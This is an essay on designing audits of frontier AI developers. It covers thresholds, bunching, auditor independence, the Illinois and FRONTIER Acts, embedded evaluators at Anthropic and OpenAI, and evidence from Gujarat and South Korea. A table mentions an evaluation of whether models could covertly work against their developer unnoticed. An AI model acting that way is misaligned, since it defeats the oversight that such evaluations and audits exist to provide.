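An organisation near a threshold has a reason to stay below it if the audit is expensive. A company can reduce its float by buying back shares from outside investors. A charity can ask a donor to pay in January instead of December. If many organisations do this, there will be more of them than expected just below the threshold and fewer just above it.

To measure this bunching, researchers must estimate how many organisations would be in each size band if the threshold didn't exist. Suppose a state requires audits of charities with at least $1 million in revenue. The researchers sort charities into revenue bands $50,000 wide, fit a smooth curve to the number of charities in each band well away from the threshold, and extend the curve across the bands near it.

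| Revenue | Expected charities | Actual charities | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $850,000 to $900,000 | 115 | 115 | 0 |
| $900,000 to $950,000 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| $950,000 to $1 million | 105 | 150 | +45 |
| $1 million to $1.05 million | 100 | 65 | −35 |
| $1.05 million to $1.1 million | 95 | 85 | −10 |
| $1.1 million to $1.15 million | 90 | 90 | 0 |

The band just below $1 million has 45 more charities than expected, and the two bands above it together have 45 fewer. The simplest explanation is that 45 charities held their revenue down. Some of them may otherwise have had revenue as high as $1.1 million, in which case they gave up almost $100,000 to avoid an audit. Economists use such reductions to estimate how costly organisations consider a rule.

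The counts don't show how the charities stayed below the threshold. One may have turned down a grant and helped fewer people, while another may have recorded a December donation in January. The counts may also have other explanations, such as a preference for round numbers or several rules starting at the same figure.

### What studies of thresholds have found

In *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Regulatory Thresholds*, Travis St. Clair (2016) studied New York charities when the state required an audit above $250,000 in revenue. He found that more charities than expected reported revenue just below that figure. Even a modest audit fee could pay for weeks of staff time at a charity of that size, so it is not surprising that charities respond to the threshold.

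Much larger organisations also respond to size thresholds. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2024), Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu found that US listed companies bunched below several float thresholds introduced between 1992 and 2012. From this, they estimated that disclosure and governance rules together cost the median listed company 4.1% of its market value. The estimate covers much more than audits, and it depends on a model of how companies trade off size against regulation.

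The SEC argues that the cost of regulation has helped to reduce the number of public companies. The number filing on its domestic forms fell from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024. Ewens, Xiao and Xu estimated that regulatory costs are high, but found that they explain only a small part of the decline in listed companies. If they are right, exempting four-fifths of companies from the auditor's report on controls will not bring many new companies to the market.

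In *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010), Peter Iliev examined how compliance affected companies. When section 404 took effect in 2004, companies with a float below $75 million could delay compliance. Iliev compared companies just above this threshold with companies just below it, which should otherwise have been similar. Some companies had kept their float down to stay exempt, which would have biased the comparison, so he used each company's 2002 float to predict which side of the threshold it would have been on.

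He found that companies above the line reported their earnings more cautiously, as Congress had hoped. Their audit fees also roughly doubled, and the net effect was to lower the market value of small companies. His main comparison can't separate the effect of the auditor's report from that of the managers' own assessment, because companies below $75 million could delay both.

These costs also come from the first years of section 404. The SEC's staff reported in 2011 that audit fees had risen steeply when the section took effect, but that compliance costs fell significantly after regulators issued a new auditing standard and clearer guidance for managers. The first AI audits will probably be expensive for similar reasons, since nobody has done many of them, so lawmakers shouldn't base a permanent threshold on their cost.

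### Why frontier AI is different

An accounting regulator can exempt thousands of small organisations without much danger. If a company with a float of $50 million publishes false accounts, its outside shareholders can lose about $50 million. The possible loss is roughly proportional to the company's size, so a threshold that covers 93.5% of the total float also covers most of the possible harm to shareholders.

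The same reasoning fails for catastrophic risk. Suppose the smallest of six frontier AI developers accounts for 2% of their combined spending. An audit law that exempts it covers 98% of the spending, but the exempt developer's model could be the one that thieves steal or that helps someone make a biological weapon. Most of the harm would fall on people who had never invested in the company or bought anything from it.

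Cost is also a weaker reason to exempt a frontier developer from audits. Suppose an audit costs $2 million. For a developer that has just reached the FRONTIER Act's lower spending threshold, one audit would be 0.2% of its AI spending over three years, and annual audits would be about 0.6%. The English charities that have just left the examination regime spent a larger share of their income on a much lighter check.

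A test that requires companies to exceed more than one threshold can miss large AI developers. Under the British two-of-three test, an independent laboratory with 40 employees, no sales and £3 billion worth of chips would count as small. The FRONTIER Act has the same gap, because it covers only developers that exceed both of its financial thresholds. Requiring them to exceed only one would be safer. The Act would then cover all four of the hypothetical developers compared earlier, including the research laboratory with no revenue. It would still exempt most small companies, because a developer must also have trained a frontier model.

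Bunching just below a threshold would be hard to detect among AI developers. Six developers are too few for a researcher to fit a smooth curve, and one that reports $490 million in revenue may be avoiding a $500 million threshold or may have earned that amount. To tell which, a regulator would have to inspect the developer's accounts, which it can do only if developers below the threshold have to submit them.

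Some thresholds are also easier to stay under than others. Few companies would turn down $20 million in sales to avoid a $2 million audit. But a company can reclassify part of a data centre's cost at little expense, or stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations instead of 1.02 × 10^26 and lose little capability. Regulators should therefore look most closely at AI spending and training compute that fall just below a threshold.

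### Rules worth copying

The British list of companies that need an audit whatever their size is a good precedent for AI. A similar list could include any developer whose model has shown a specified dangerous ability or that holds a copy of another developer's unreleased frontier model. A financial threshold would then apply only in ordinary cases, so it would not exempt a small company known to be dangerous.

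Shareholders' power to demand an audit could also be adapted for AI developers by giving it to a regulator. Shareholders can judge their own financial risk, but most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. The regulator could demand an audit after a serious incident or a credible report from an employee. It would need to give reasons, because otherwise a hostile official could use repeated audits to punish a company.

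Smoothing should delay a developer's exit from the audit regime, but not its entry. A two-year wait before entry would leave the developer's most dangerous new models unaudited. A five-year exemption like the one the SEC has proposed would be worse, because a developer that became subject to the law in January 2029 would have no audit duty until 2034, by which time it might have trained several generations of models. Illinois, which looks at a single year's revenue, could keep a developer in the regime until its revenue had been below $400 million for two years. That figure is 80% of the entry threshold, the ratio the SEC uses now. The FRONTIER Act's three-year window already delays exit in roughly this way.

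Automatic inflation updates would do little harm to the financial thresholds but would solve only a minor problem. At 3% inflation, $500 million loses about a quarter of its value in ten years. Gains in training efficiency make a compute threshold outdated much faster. The FDIC's upward-only rule works for dollar thresholds because prices usually rise, but a compute threshold meant to track a fixed level of danger has to fall as training becomes more efficient.

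### Lighter duties for smaller developers

Smaller frontier developers could be required to have an independent examination like the one used for charities. An outside examiner might spend two or three weeks at the company checking its estimate of training compute, its revenue and AI spending, whether it ran the safety tests it promised, and whether it has basic protections against theft of the model. If the examiner found a dangerous ability or a serious failure, the company would need a full audit.

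This would also help prevent companies from deciding for themselves whether the law applies. A developer that claimed $980 million in AI spending would have to show its calculation to someone outside the company.

Charity law can accept less assurance about a small charity because less money is at stake, but a small AI developer's model may be as dangerous as a large one's, and a lighter examination could miss the danger. Examiners should therefore save time by writing shorter reports and holding fewer interviews, not by cutting tests of dangerous abilities or security. A developer with 60 employees has fewer committees and procedures to review than one with 6,000, so the examination can be shorter even with the same tests of the model.

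The examiner's report would also need to have a name other than "audit" and to state what the examiner had not checked. Otherwise a small developer could show it to customers as proof that its model was safe.

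## Who appoints, pays and dismisses the auditor

If a developer hires and pays its auditor and decides whether to keep it, the auditor is examining its own customer and may lose next year's contract over a harsh report. Company and charity laws have moved some of these decisions away from managers. The Illinois Act and the FRONTIER Act both leave them with the developer, though under the FRONTIER Act its most important reports would go straight to the government.

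### When an auditor gains by hiding a fault

The accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo analysed this problem in two papers in 1981. In *Auditor Size and Audit Quality*, she defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a fault and report it. An auditor that reports a fault risks losing the extra profit it makes from a client it already knows. It earns more from that client than a newcomer could, because it has already paid to learn how the client works and the client would find it expensive to switch.

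A simplified version of her argument compares two amounts. An auditor that has found a fault gains by hiding it if

d × V > p × L

- V is the profit the auditor expects from keeping the client, beyond what the same staff could earn elsewhere.
- d is the amount by which reporting the fault raises the chance of losing the client.
- p is the chance that someone later exposes the auditor's silence.
- L is what the auditor would then lose in fines, lawsuits and other clients.

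Suppose a firm makes an extra $500,000 a year from an AI developer and expects to keep the contract for eight years, so V is $4 million, ignoring interest. The firm discovers that the developer skipped a safety test. Reporting this would raise the chance that the developer drops the firm from 10% to 60%, an expected loss of 50% of $4 million, or $2 million. Staying silent would carry a 5% chance of exposure, which would cost the firm $20 million, an expected loss of $1 million. A firm that cared only about money would therefore hide the fault.

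The table shows how different rules could change the result. All the figures are invented.

| Rule | What changes | Gain from hiding | Expected cost | Better choice for the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $2 million | $1 million | Hide |
| Independent committee decides on dismissal | d falls to 20% | $0.8 million | $1 million | Report |
| Three-year limit on the contract | V falls to $1.5 million | $0.75 million | $1 million | Report |
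| Regulator has some audits repeated | p rises to 12% | $2 million | $2.4 million | Report |
| Heavier penalties for auditors | L rises to $50 million | $2 million | $2.5 million | Report |
| Immunity from lawsuits | L falls to $10 million | $2 million | $0.5 million | Hide |

Banning pay that depends on the result would not stop the auditor from hiding the fault, because it would still want next year's contract. If the developer offered a $1 million bonus for a clean report, the auditor would gain $3 million by hiding the fault. Banning the bonus would reduce that gain to $2 million.

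DeAngelo argued that large audit firms have more to lose from being exposed for a lenient audit because they have more clients who might leave. Most specialists in AI safety are small. A firm with three developers as clients loses a third of its business if one drops it, but has only two other clients to lose if it is exposed for going easy on that one.

Bad audits are also less likely to be exposed when they cover AI safety rather than accounts. A company that invents profits tends to run out of cash eventually, but a skipped safety test may never be discovered unless something goes wrong. Even then, the auditor can't lose more than it owns, so a firm with $30 million in assets would lose little more in a $10 billion disaster than in a $30 million one.

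The model leaves out professional pride, which keeps many auditors honest. It also leaves out an easier way to please a client, which is to check less carefully. An auditor that never opens the test logs finds no faults there to hide, and if one emerges later, the auditor can say it made a mistake.

### Appointment in company and charity law

The weakest arrangement lets managers choose the auditor. A finance director who has overstated profits can then dismiss the people checking the accounts, and a chief executive who rushed a model's release could likewise dismiss a safety auditor.

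Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act took the choice of auditor away from managers at US listed companies. It makes the board's audit committee directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor, and for settling the auditor's disputes with managers. Committee members must be independent directors, who may not take consulting or other fees from the company beyond their pay as directors. The company must also give the committee enough money to pay the auditor, so managers can't weaken an audit by cutting its budget.

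Having a committee of directors appoint the auditor suits financial audits better than safety audits. Directors answer to shareholders, who lose money if managers falsify the accounts. But shareholders may profit from the early release of a risky model, even if it endangers everyone else, so a committee that is fully independent of managers could still prefer a lenient safety auditor. The committee would help most when managers are hiding a problem from the board.

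In British public companies, shareholders normally appoint the auditor at the annual meeting that considers the accounts. They can remove the auditor early by a simple majority, but whoever proposes this must give 28 days' notice. The auditor can also have a written defence sent to every shareholder. Most shareholders know little about the auditor's work, so they usually accept the board's candidate. A shareholder vote is also no check on a founder who holds most of the votes.

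EU Regulation 537/2014 adds competition to the appointment of auditors at listed companies, banks and insurers. When appointing a new auditor, the company's audit committee must normally run a tender, recommend at least two candidates, and say which it prefers and why. If the board proposes a different candidate to shareholders, it must give reasons. The company may not exclude smaller audit firms from bidding.

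A tender can tempt firms to bid below cost in the first year and make up the loss later. In her other 1981 paper, on this "low balling", DeAngelo argued that the profit an auditor still expects from a client can weaken its independence, but the low bid itself does not, because the auditor has already taken the first-year loss by the time it finds a fault. A very low bid is therefore a warning that the bidder expects large profits in later years. A tender also needs bidders, and there may be only one or two firms able to examine a frontier developer.

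California requires the boards of larger charities to appoint an audit committee, which recommends which auditor to hire or dismiss and can negotiate the auditor's fee. No member of staff may sit on the committee, including the chief executive and the treasurer. Members of the charity's finance committee must make up less than half of the audit committee and may not chair it. Anyone with a material financial interest in a business that deals with the charity is also barred. An AI law with the same rule would bar an executive whose company sells computing to a developer from the committee that picks the developer's auditor.

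Organisations that need a Single Audit, the US audit of federal grant money, must follow procurement rules and normally seek competing offers. They must ask each bidder for its latest peer review, in which another audit firm checks the quality of its work, and they consider it along with the bidder's experience, staff and price. The review gives a small charity some evidence of quality that it couldn't gather itself, but nothing similar exists yet for AI auditors.

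### Explaining a change of auditor

A company that dislikes its auditor's opinion can look for a firm that will give a more favourable one. This is called opinion shopping. US securities rules make it harder by requiring a listed company to announce a change of auditor within four business days. The company must say whether it dismissed the old auditor, whether that auditor's reports for the past two years were unfavourable, and whether the two had disagreed about the accounts or the scope of the audit. It must also disclose certain consultations with the new auditor before hiring it, such as asking what opinion it would give. The old auditor must write a public letter stating whether it agrees with the company's disclosures.

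Suppose an auditor objects that a company has recorded a $30 million sale a year early, and the company dismisses the auditor. Investors and the new auditor will soon learn about the disputed sale. The new auditor takes a bigger risk if it accepts the company's accounting, because everyone now knows to check that sale. The company gains less from the dismissal, so d falls, and the chance of exposure, p, rises.

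Under a rule like this, X would have had to tell the public whether it had disagreed with FTI Consulting before hiring BDO for its next Digital Services Act audit.

Disclosing auditor changes doesn't stop opinion shopping altogether. In *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (2000), Clive Lennox estimated which opinions British companies would have received if they had made the opposite decision about whether to change auditors. He found that they would have received unfavourable opinions more often, which suggests that companies make these decisions in ways that help them avoid such opinions. Some do this by keeping a lenient auditor, which a rule about disclosing changes can't reveal.

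### What Illinois leaves to the developer

The Illinois General Assembly lets a developer pay its auditor, but not on terms that depend on the audit's results. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including by having employed or contracted with experts in frontier model safety.

The Act doesn't require a board committee to choose the auditor, so managers can hire the firm that will examine their work. It also has no rule on dismissing the auditor. A developer that learns in October that a bad report is coming could end the contract, hire another firm and tell no one. Readers who compared two years' reports could see from the signatures that the lead auditor had changed, but they wouldn't know why. If the dismissed firm never finished a report, its name might not appear anywhere.

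The Act's penalties apply to developers and not to auditors, so the state can't use it to fine an auditor that signs a false report. The auditor still risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit under other laws.

The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The materials presumably also include test logs and internal emails, but the Act doesn't mention interviews with staff or access to the models themselves. The auditor's report must cover whether senior staff have real authority over safety. An auditor could argue that it needs both interviews and model access to assess this, but a developer could answer that documents are enough.

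The developer can also impose security rules that make the auditor work on its premises, restrict note-taking and copying, and require confidentiality. These limits are sensible for a file that explains how to defeat a model's safeguards. But an auditor that reads 4,000 pages of test logs and isn't allowed to take notes can't easily defend its conclusions afterwards, and no second auditor can check how it reached them. The report must describe the information the auditor reviewed, but the Act doesn't expressly require a list of what the developer refused to show.

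A confidentiality agreement might also prevent the auditor from warning the state about a serious fault during the 30 days that the developer has to redact and publish the report. Illinois could fix much of this while still letting developers choose their auditors. It could require an independent board committee to appoint the auditor, the developer to notify the state of any change of auditor and include a letter from the outgoing one, and the auditor to send its full report directly to the state.

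### Reports that go straight to the government

The FRONTIER Act copies most of the Illinois terms for its annual compliance audits. Its July text, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, goes further by giving the auditor a right of access to the developer's personnel and systems as well as its materials. The text is unclear on how much of the audit report officials would see. One clause gives them access to a redacted version, but another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send an unredacted copy to the Commerce Department official in charge.

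Very large developers would face stricter terms. The developer would still choose its IVO, the licensed body that judges its safeguards. But the IVO would report at least twice a year, more often if it chose, and would send each report to the official and the developer at the same time. The developer could impose security rules on the IVO only if they were reasonable and "narrowly tailored", and the report would have to describe any material limit on what the IVO could examine.

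Suppose an IVO reports on 1 March that a developer's defences against theft are inadequate. The developer has until 15 March to tell the IVO what it will do about them. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough, and the developer must send both its response and the opinion to the official by 31 March. If the IVO later learns something that invalidates an earlier favourable finding, it must report that within seven days.

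This makes a bad report very hard to suppress. But the bill doesn't stop an IVO from showing the developer a draft, so the two could still negotiate before the formal report exists. Section 5, which governs IVOs, has no rule on dismissal, although the official could add one by regulation.

The official could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to check an IVO's findings or after a serious incident. In the model, this raises p. How much it does so depends on who carries out the assessment, because an IVO that checks its own work is unlikely to reveal that it kept quiet about a problem. The official can require "a licensed IVO" to prepare a report, which could mean a different one from the developer's, but the bill should make this explicit.

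Another clause lowers L. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed, unless the IVO's willful misconduct caused death or serious injury, and victims would need clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that knowingly hid a danger might still be liable, but one that avoided looking for it would probably be safe from lawsuits. It could still lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. The clause may be necessary to persuade anyone to take the job, since a single claim could bankrupt a small firm. But it also protects careless auditors, so the threat of losing the licence has to be the main deterrent to carelessness.

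### The board committee in the White House Accord

According to the National Law Review, the voluntary White House Accord calls for each company to have four layers of checks: internal controls on its models, an internal team that tests those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee.

The committee would receive reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and make sure that the company fixes any problems. This would give a safety team that managers have overruled another route to the directors. But the Accord, unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, doesn't give the committee the job of appointing, paying or dismissing the auditor, so managers can keep all three decisions.

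The Accord also doesn't define what makes an auditor independent or qualified, or require companies to publish the results. It doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards. Because the text allows an "auditor or evaluator", a company could arguably comply by having an outsider test one set of controls rather than audit the whole organisation.

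### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works inside a developer for weeks or months, with some of the access its employees have. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring such evaluators into his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. The two companies have since carried out these pledges in different ways.

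Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business Faculty would lead the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. In the model, a partner like Accenture has a larger V than it would from the evaluation fee alone, because a harsh report could also endanger the joint business.

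On 15 October Anthropic announced much stronger terms for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and investigates incidents. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing what they cover.

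Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest do narrow investigations and need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review. Even an unpaid evaluator in that position has a reason to be agreeable, because better access is valuable to it and Anthropic decides who gets it.

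UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. METR has similar access, but Anthropic invited it and could decline to renew the arrangement, whereas a bank inspector works for the regulator and the bank can't dismiss them.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary by thezvi, describes the terms and the criticism of them.

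| Evaluator | Work for OpenAI | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; may not publish results on internal-only models |
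| Goodfire | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. So if an employee said that a test had been skipped, and no document supported this, the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

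thezvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall well short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. The evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, can speak only to certain staff and are there for a short time. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is what a compliance auditor in Illinois would have to report on. OpenAI described the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, and thezvi thought that plausible. If so, the Accord asks for less than the Illinois Act does.

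The short contracts also create the problem DeAngelo described. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a follow-on assessment with broader access in early 2027, and METR has a second project pending agreement on its scope. OpenAI will see the first results before deciding whether the work continues, so both evaluators could lose that work if they offend the company. That doesn't mean either will soften its findings, and a nonprofit known for independence would damage itself badly if it did.

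Staff who talk to evaluators may have even more to lose. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on handling sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

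The Illinois Act wouldn't clearly prevent a dispute like this. Its whistleblower section protects safety staff who report certain dangers or violations to the state, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but it doesn't list the auditor. The legislature could add the auditor with a few words, and should, because an audit depends on employees being willing to explain what the documents leave out.

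### Arguments for developer choice

One of the main reasons developers want to choose their own auditors is that they know which outsiders understand their systems, while a regulator might appoint a respected firm that has never examined a large training run. This is a good reason to consult developers, but not to let them make the final choice. A developer could propose four qualified firms and let the regulator pick one, or object to an appointment on stated grounds.

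Security is a more serious concern. An auditor may see unreleased models, weaknesses in their safeguards and plans that a rival would pay for, so a developer would reasonably want to vet anyone with that access. But having a regulator appoint the auditor need not give more people access. The regulator can require security checks for every auditor it appoints, and the developer can keep its rules on copying and on-site work.

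In some tests, the evaluator can also keep its prompts secret from the developer. AVERI, an institute Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, ran a pilot with Google DeepMind in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Google's researchers expect this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. A government could use sensitive questions about weapons without revealing them to the company, which removes one obstacle to government testing. This method doesn't protect the developer's own secrets during an audit of the whole organisation.

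Developers can also act faster than a government department that must run a procurement process. Speed matters after an incident, when evidence may disappear within days. It matters much less for an annual audit, because a regulator can appoint the auditor months in advance. Private arrangements aren't always quick either. OpenAI took 65 days to get from Altman's pledge to its four signed agreements, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA.

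### Regulator choice and public auditors

If a regulator picks the auditor and the developer can't dismiss it, the auditor no longer risks losing the contract by reporting a fault. In the example above, d falls to nearly zero, and the auditor has no financial reason to hide the skipped test. Researchers have tried assigning auditors in other fields, and their results help show how far this holds in practice.

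An auditor appointed by the regulator may try to please the regulator instead. Officials could also appoint a hostile auditor for a company they dislike, or a weak one because they dislike regulation. Both risks are greater when an administration has strong views on particular AI companies. Choosing the auditor by lot from a list of qualified firms, for a fixed term, would leave officials less room for favouritism, though they would still control which firms got onto the list.

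A government could also employ the auditors itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared audits in nine settings, including aviation, medical software, listed companies' accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the work where the risks were severe and uncertain, the information was sensitive, checking was expensive and a few companies dominated the industry. Private auditors did more where there were many similar items to check, such as radio devices.

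The comparison describes what governments do, but the researchers didn't measure which audits work best. For AI, they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could do governance and security audits, along with simpler tests that only put questions to a model. Under that division, a private firm could do the Illinois compliance audit, but government experts should take part in the riskiest of the tests that inform a federal judgement of adequacy.

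The usual objection is that a government can't hire enough experts. Stein and colleagues estimate that a country like the United States would need hundreds of staff, a figure they scaled roughly from other regulators to the size of the AI industry in 2024. Hiring 300 people at $400,000 each per year, including salaries and equipment, would cost $120 million a year, which a levy of $20 million on each of six developers would cover. That levy would be 0.6% of the roughly $3.3 billion a year that a developer just inside the FRONTIER Act's top tier spends on AI. Recruitment is a bigger obstacle than money, since the same people could earn far more at the companies they would be auditing and might hope to work there later.

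Public auditors also have an employer with its own interests. A government that wants to use a new model in its armed forces, or to stay ahead of a foreign rival, may not welcome a finding that delays the release. An audit body would need a budget and a director that the departments buying AI don't control, and a duty to publish its conclusions even when they inconvenience the government.

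## What happens when someone else assigns the auditor

In theory, an auditor has less reason to hide a client's faults if the client can't dismiss it. The best test of this was in Gujarat, India, where economists assigned pollution auditors to factories at random and then checked the auditors' measurements. South Korea and England have also taken the choice of auditor away from many organisations. Neither ran an experiment, but their experience suggests that the auditor's fee matters about as much as who chooses the auditor.

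### How Gujarat's factories chose their auditors

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to have an outside audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the smoke and wastewater, and sent a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. An auditor could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for filing inaccurate reports.

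Regulators, auditors and factories all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the audits were unreliable (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost an estimated 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably saving money by skipping some measurements.

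### The experiment

The researchers and the regulator studied 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They chose about half at random for a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010, and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it;
- a central fund, not the factory, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit;
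- engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat readings earned more.

To set the bonus, the researchers took the gap between the auditor's reading and the repeat reading for each pollutant, divided it by the usual spread of the repeat readings, and averaged the results. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000 rupees.

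Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. An auditor that invents a reading has good reason to choose one in that range, because it passes without looking suspiciously low.

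Across all pollutants, old-system auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. For soot and dust, though, 39% of the new-system auditors' readings were still in the range just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. The same firm tended to report more pollution at factories where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

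### Whether the factories polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' own research network, puts the reduction at 28%. The 0.21 figure depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

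Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. In more than 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or had the factory's power cut off. It did so in less than 10% of cases where the reading was under 1.5 times the limit, so a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

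The same could happen with AI audits. An assigned auditor might truthfully report that a developer skipped a safety test, but Illinois's fines are so small that the developer would have little reason to delay a valuable product.

Random assignment also didn't stop factories from avoiding the audit altogether. Each year, about 30% of those assigned to the new system filed no report, about the same share as under the old system. Some had closed or weren't covered, while others disputed that the law applied to them or risked a penalty.

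### Why the parts can't be separated

Factories under the new system got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from assigning the auditor. The researchers had too few factories to test each part alone, and they expected some parts to fail without the others:

- if auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money or pass it back to the factory;
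- if factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in business even when someone repeats a few readings;
- if the fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling, even an assigned auditor will be tempted to invent results.

When the bonus began in 2010, reported pollution under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system, after falling during 2009. This suggests that the bonus itself made auditors more accurate, but the researchers hadn't randomised it, and something else may have changed at the same time.

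Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither officials nor audit firms can influence the match. J-PAL reports that factories pay a fixed price.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national audit rules that also require random assignment. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines, and an auditor's listed jobs include audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company behind the project), so a company might still be able to hire its own auditor for some purposes. Enforcement is another weakness. Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at state pollution boards were vacant, and that the boards often rely on other authorities to close a plant or collect compensation.

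### South Korea's alternating system

South Korea's securities regulator has designated auditors for some companies since 1991, at first for those that seemed likely to manipulate their accounts. *The Effect Of Auditor Designation On Audit Opinion* (Ryu, 2015) describes this arrangement as unique to the country. Other companies chose their own auditors. A rule that made companies change auditors every six years didn't stop a series of large frauds in industries such as shipbuilding and construction, according to Asia Business Daily's *Conflicts Arise Over Periodic Auditor Appointment System*. Lawmakers then extended designation to ordinary companies as a last resort.

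Under the periodic system, introduced in 2019, a company chooses its auditor for six years and the regulator chooses for the next three. If the regulator chose a company's auditor for 2020 to 2022, the company could choose its own for 2023 to 2028, and the regulator would choose again starting in 2029.

Two findings give conflicting evidence on whether periodic designation improves audit quality. Kim and Kim found that it was associated with less "earnings smoothing", in which managers shift profit between years to make results look steadier. The Korean Accounting Association looked at discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' judgement rather than cash received. A figure closer to zero suggests more reliable accounts. For companies due for periodic designation, the figure fell from 0.016 in 2018 to zero in 2019, before the designated auditors had started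 work, according to Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit*.

Companies argued that this proved the benefit came from replacing the auditor, not from letting the regulator choose the replacement. That is plausible, because an auditor that knows another firm will soon examine its work has a reason to correct mistakes first. But the company also had less control over the choice of the new auditor than it would under ordinary rotation, which may have made both the company and the old auditor more careful. The accruals figures are consistent with both explanations.

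The effect on cost is also hard to isolate. The average audit fee for a listed company rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million in 2021, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Excessive Corporate Burden"... Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years*. Over the same period, South Korea introduced standard audit hours and stricter rules on companies' internal accounting controls, both of which mean more work for auditors.

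Designation probably added to the increase, because a company can't switch to another auditor if the designated one asks for too much. Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Firms' Divergent Views on the Relaxation of the Periodic Auditor Appointment* cites a fee that rose from 23 million won in 2020 to 422 million in 2021. One extreme case is weak evidence about the average, and some of the old fees may have been too low for a proper audit. Gujarat avoided the problem by setting the fee before it assigned the auditor.

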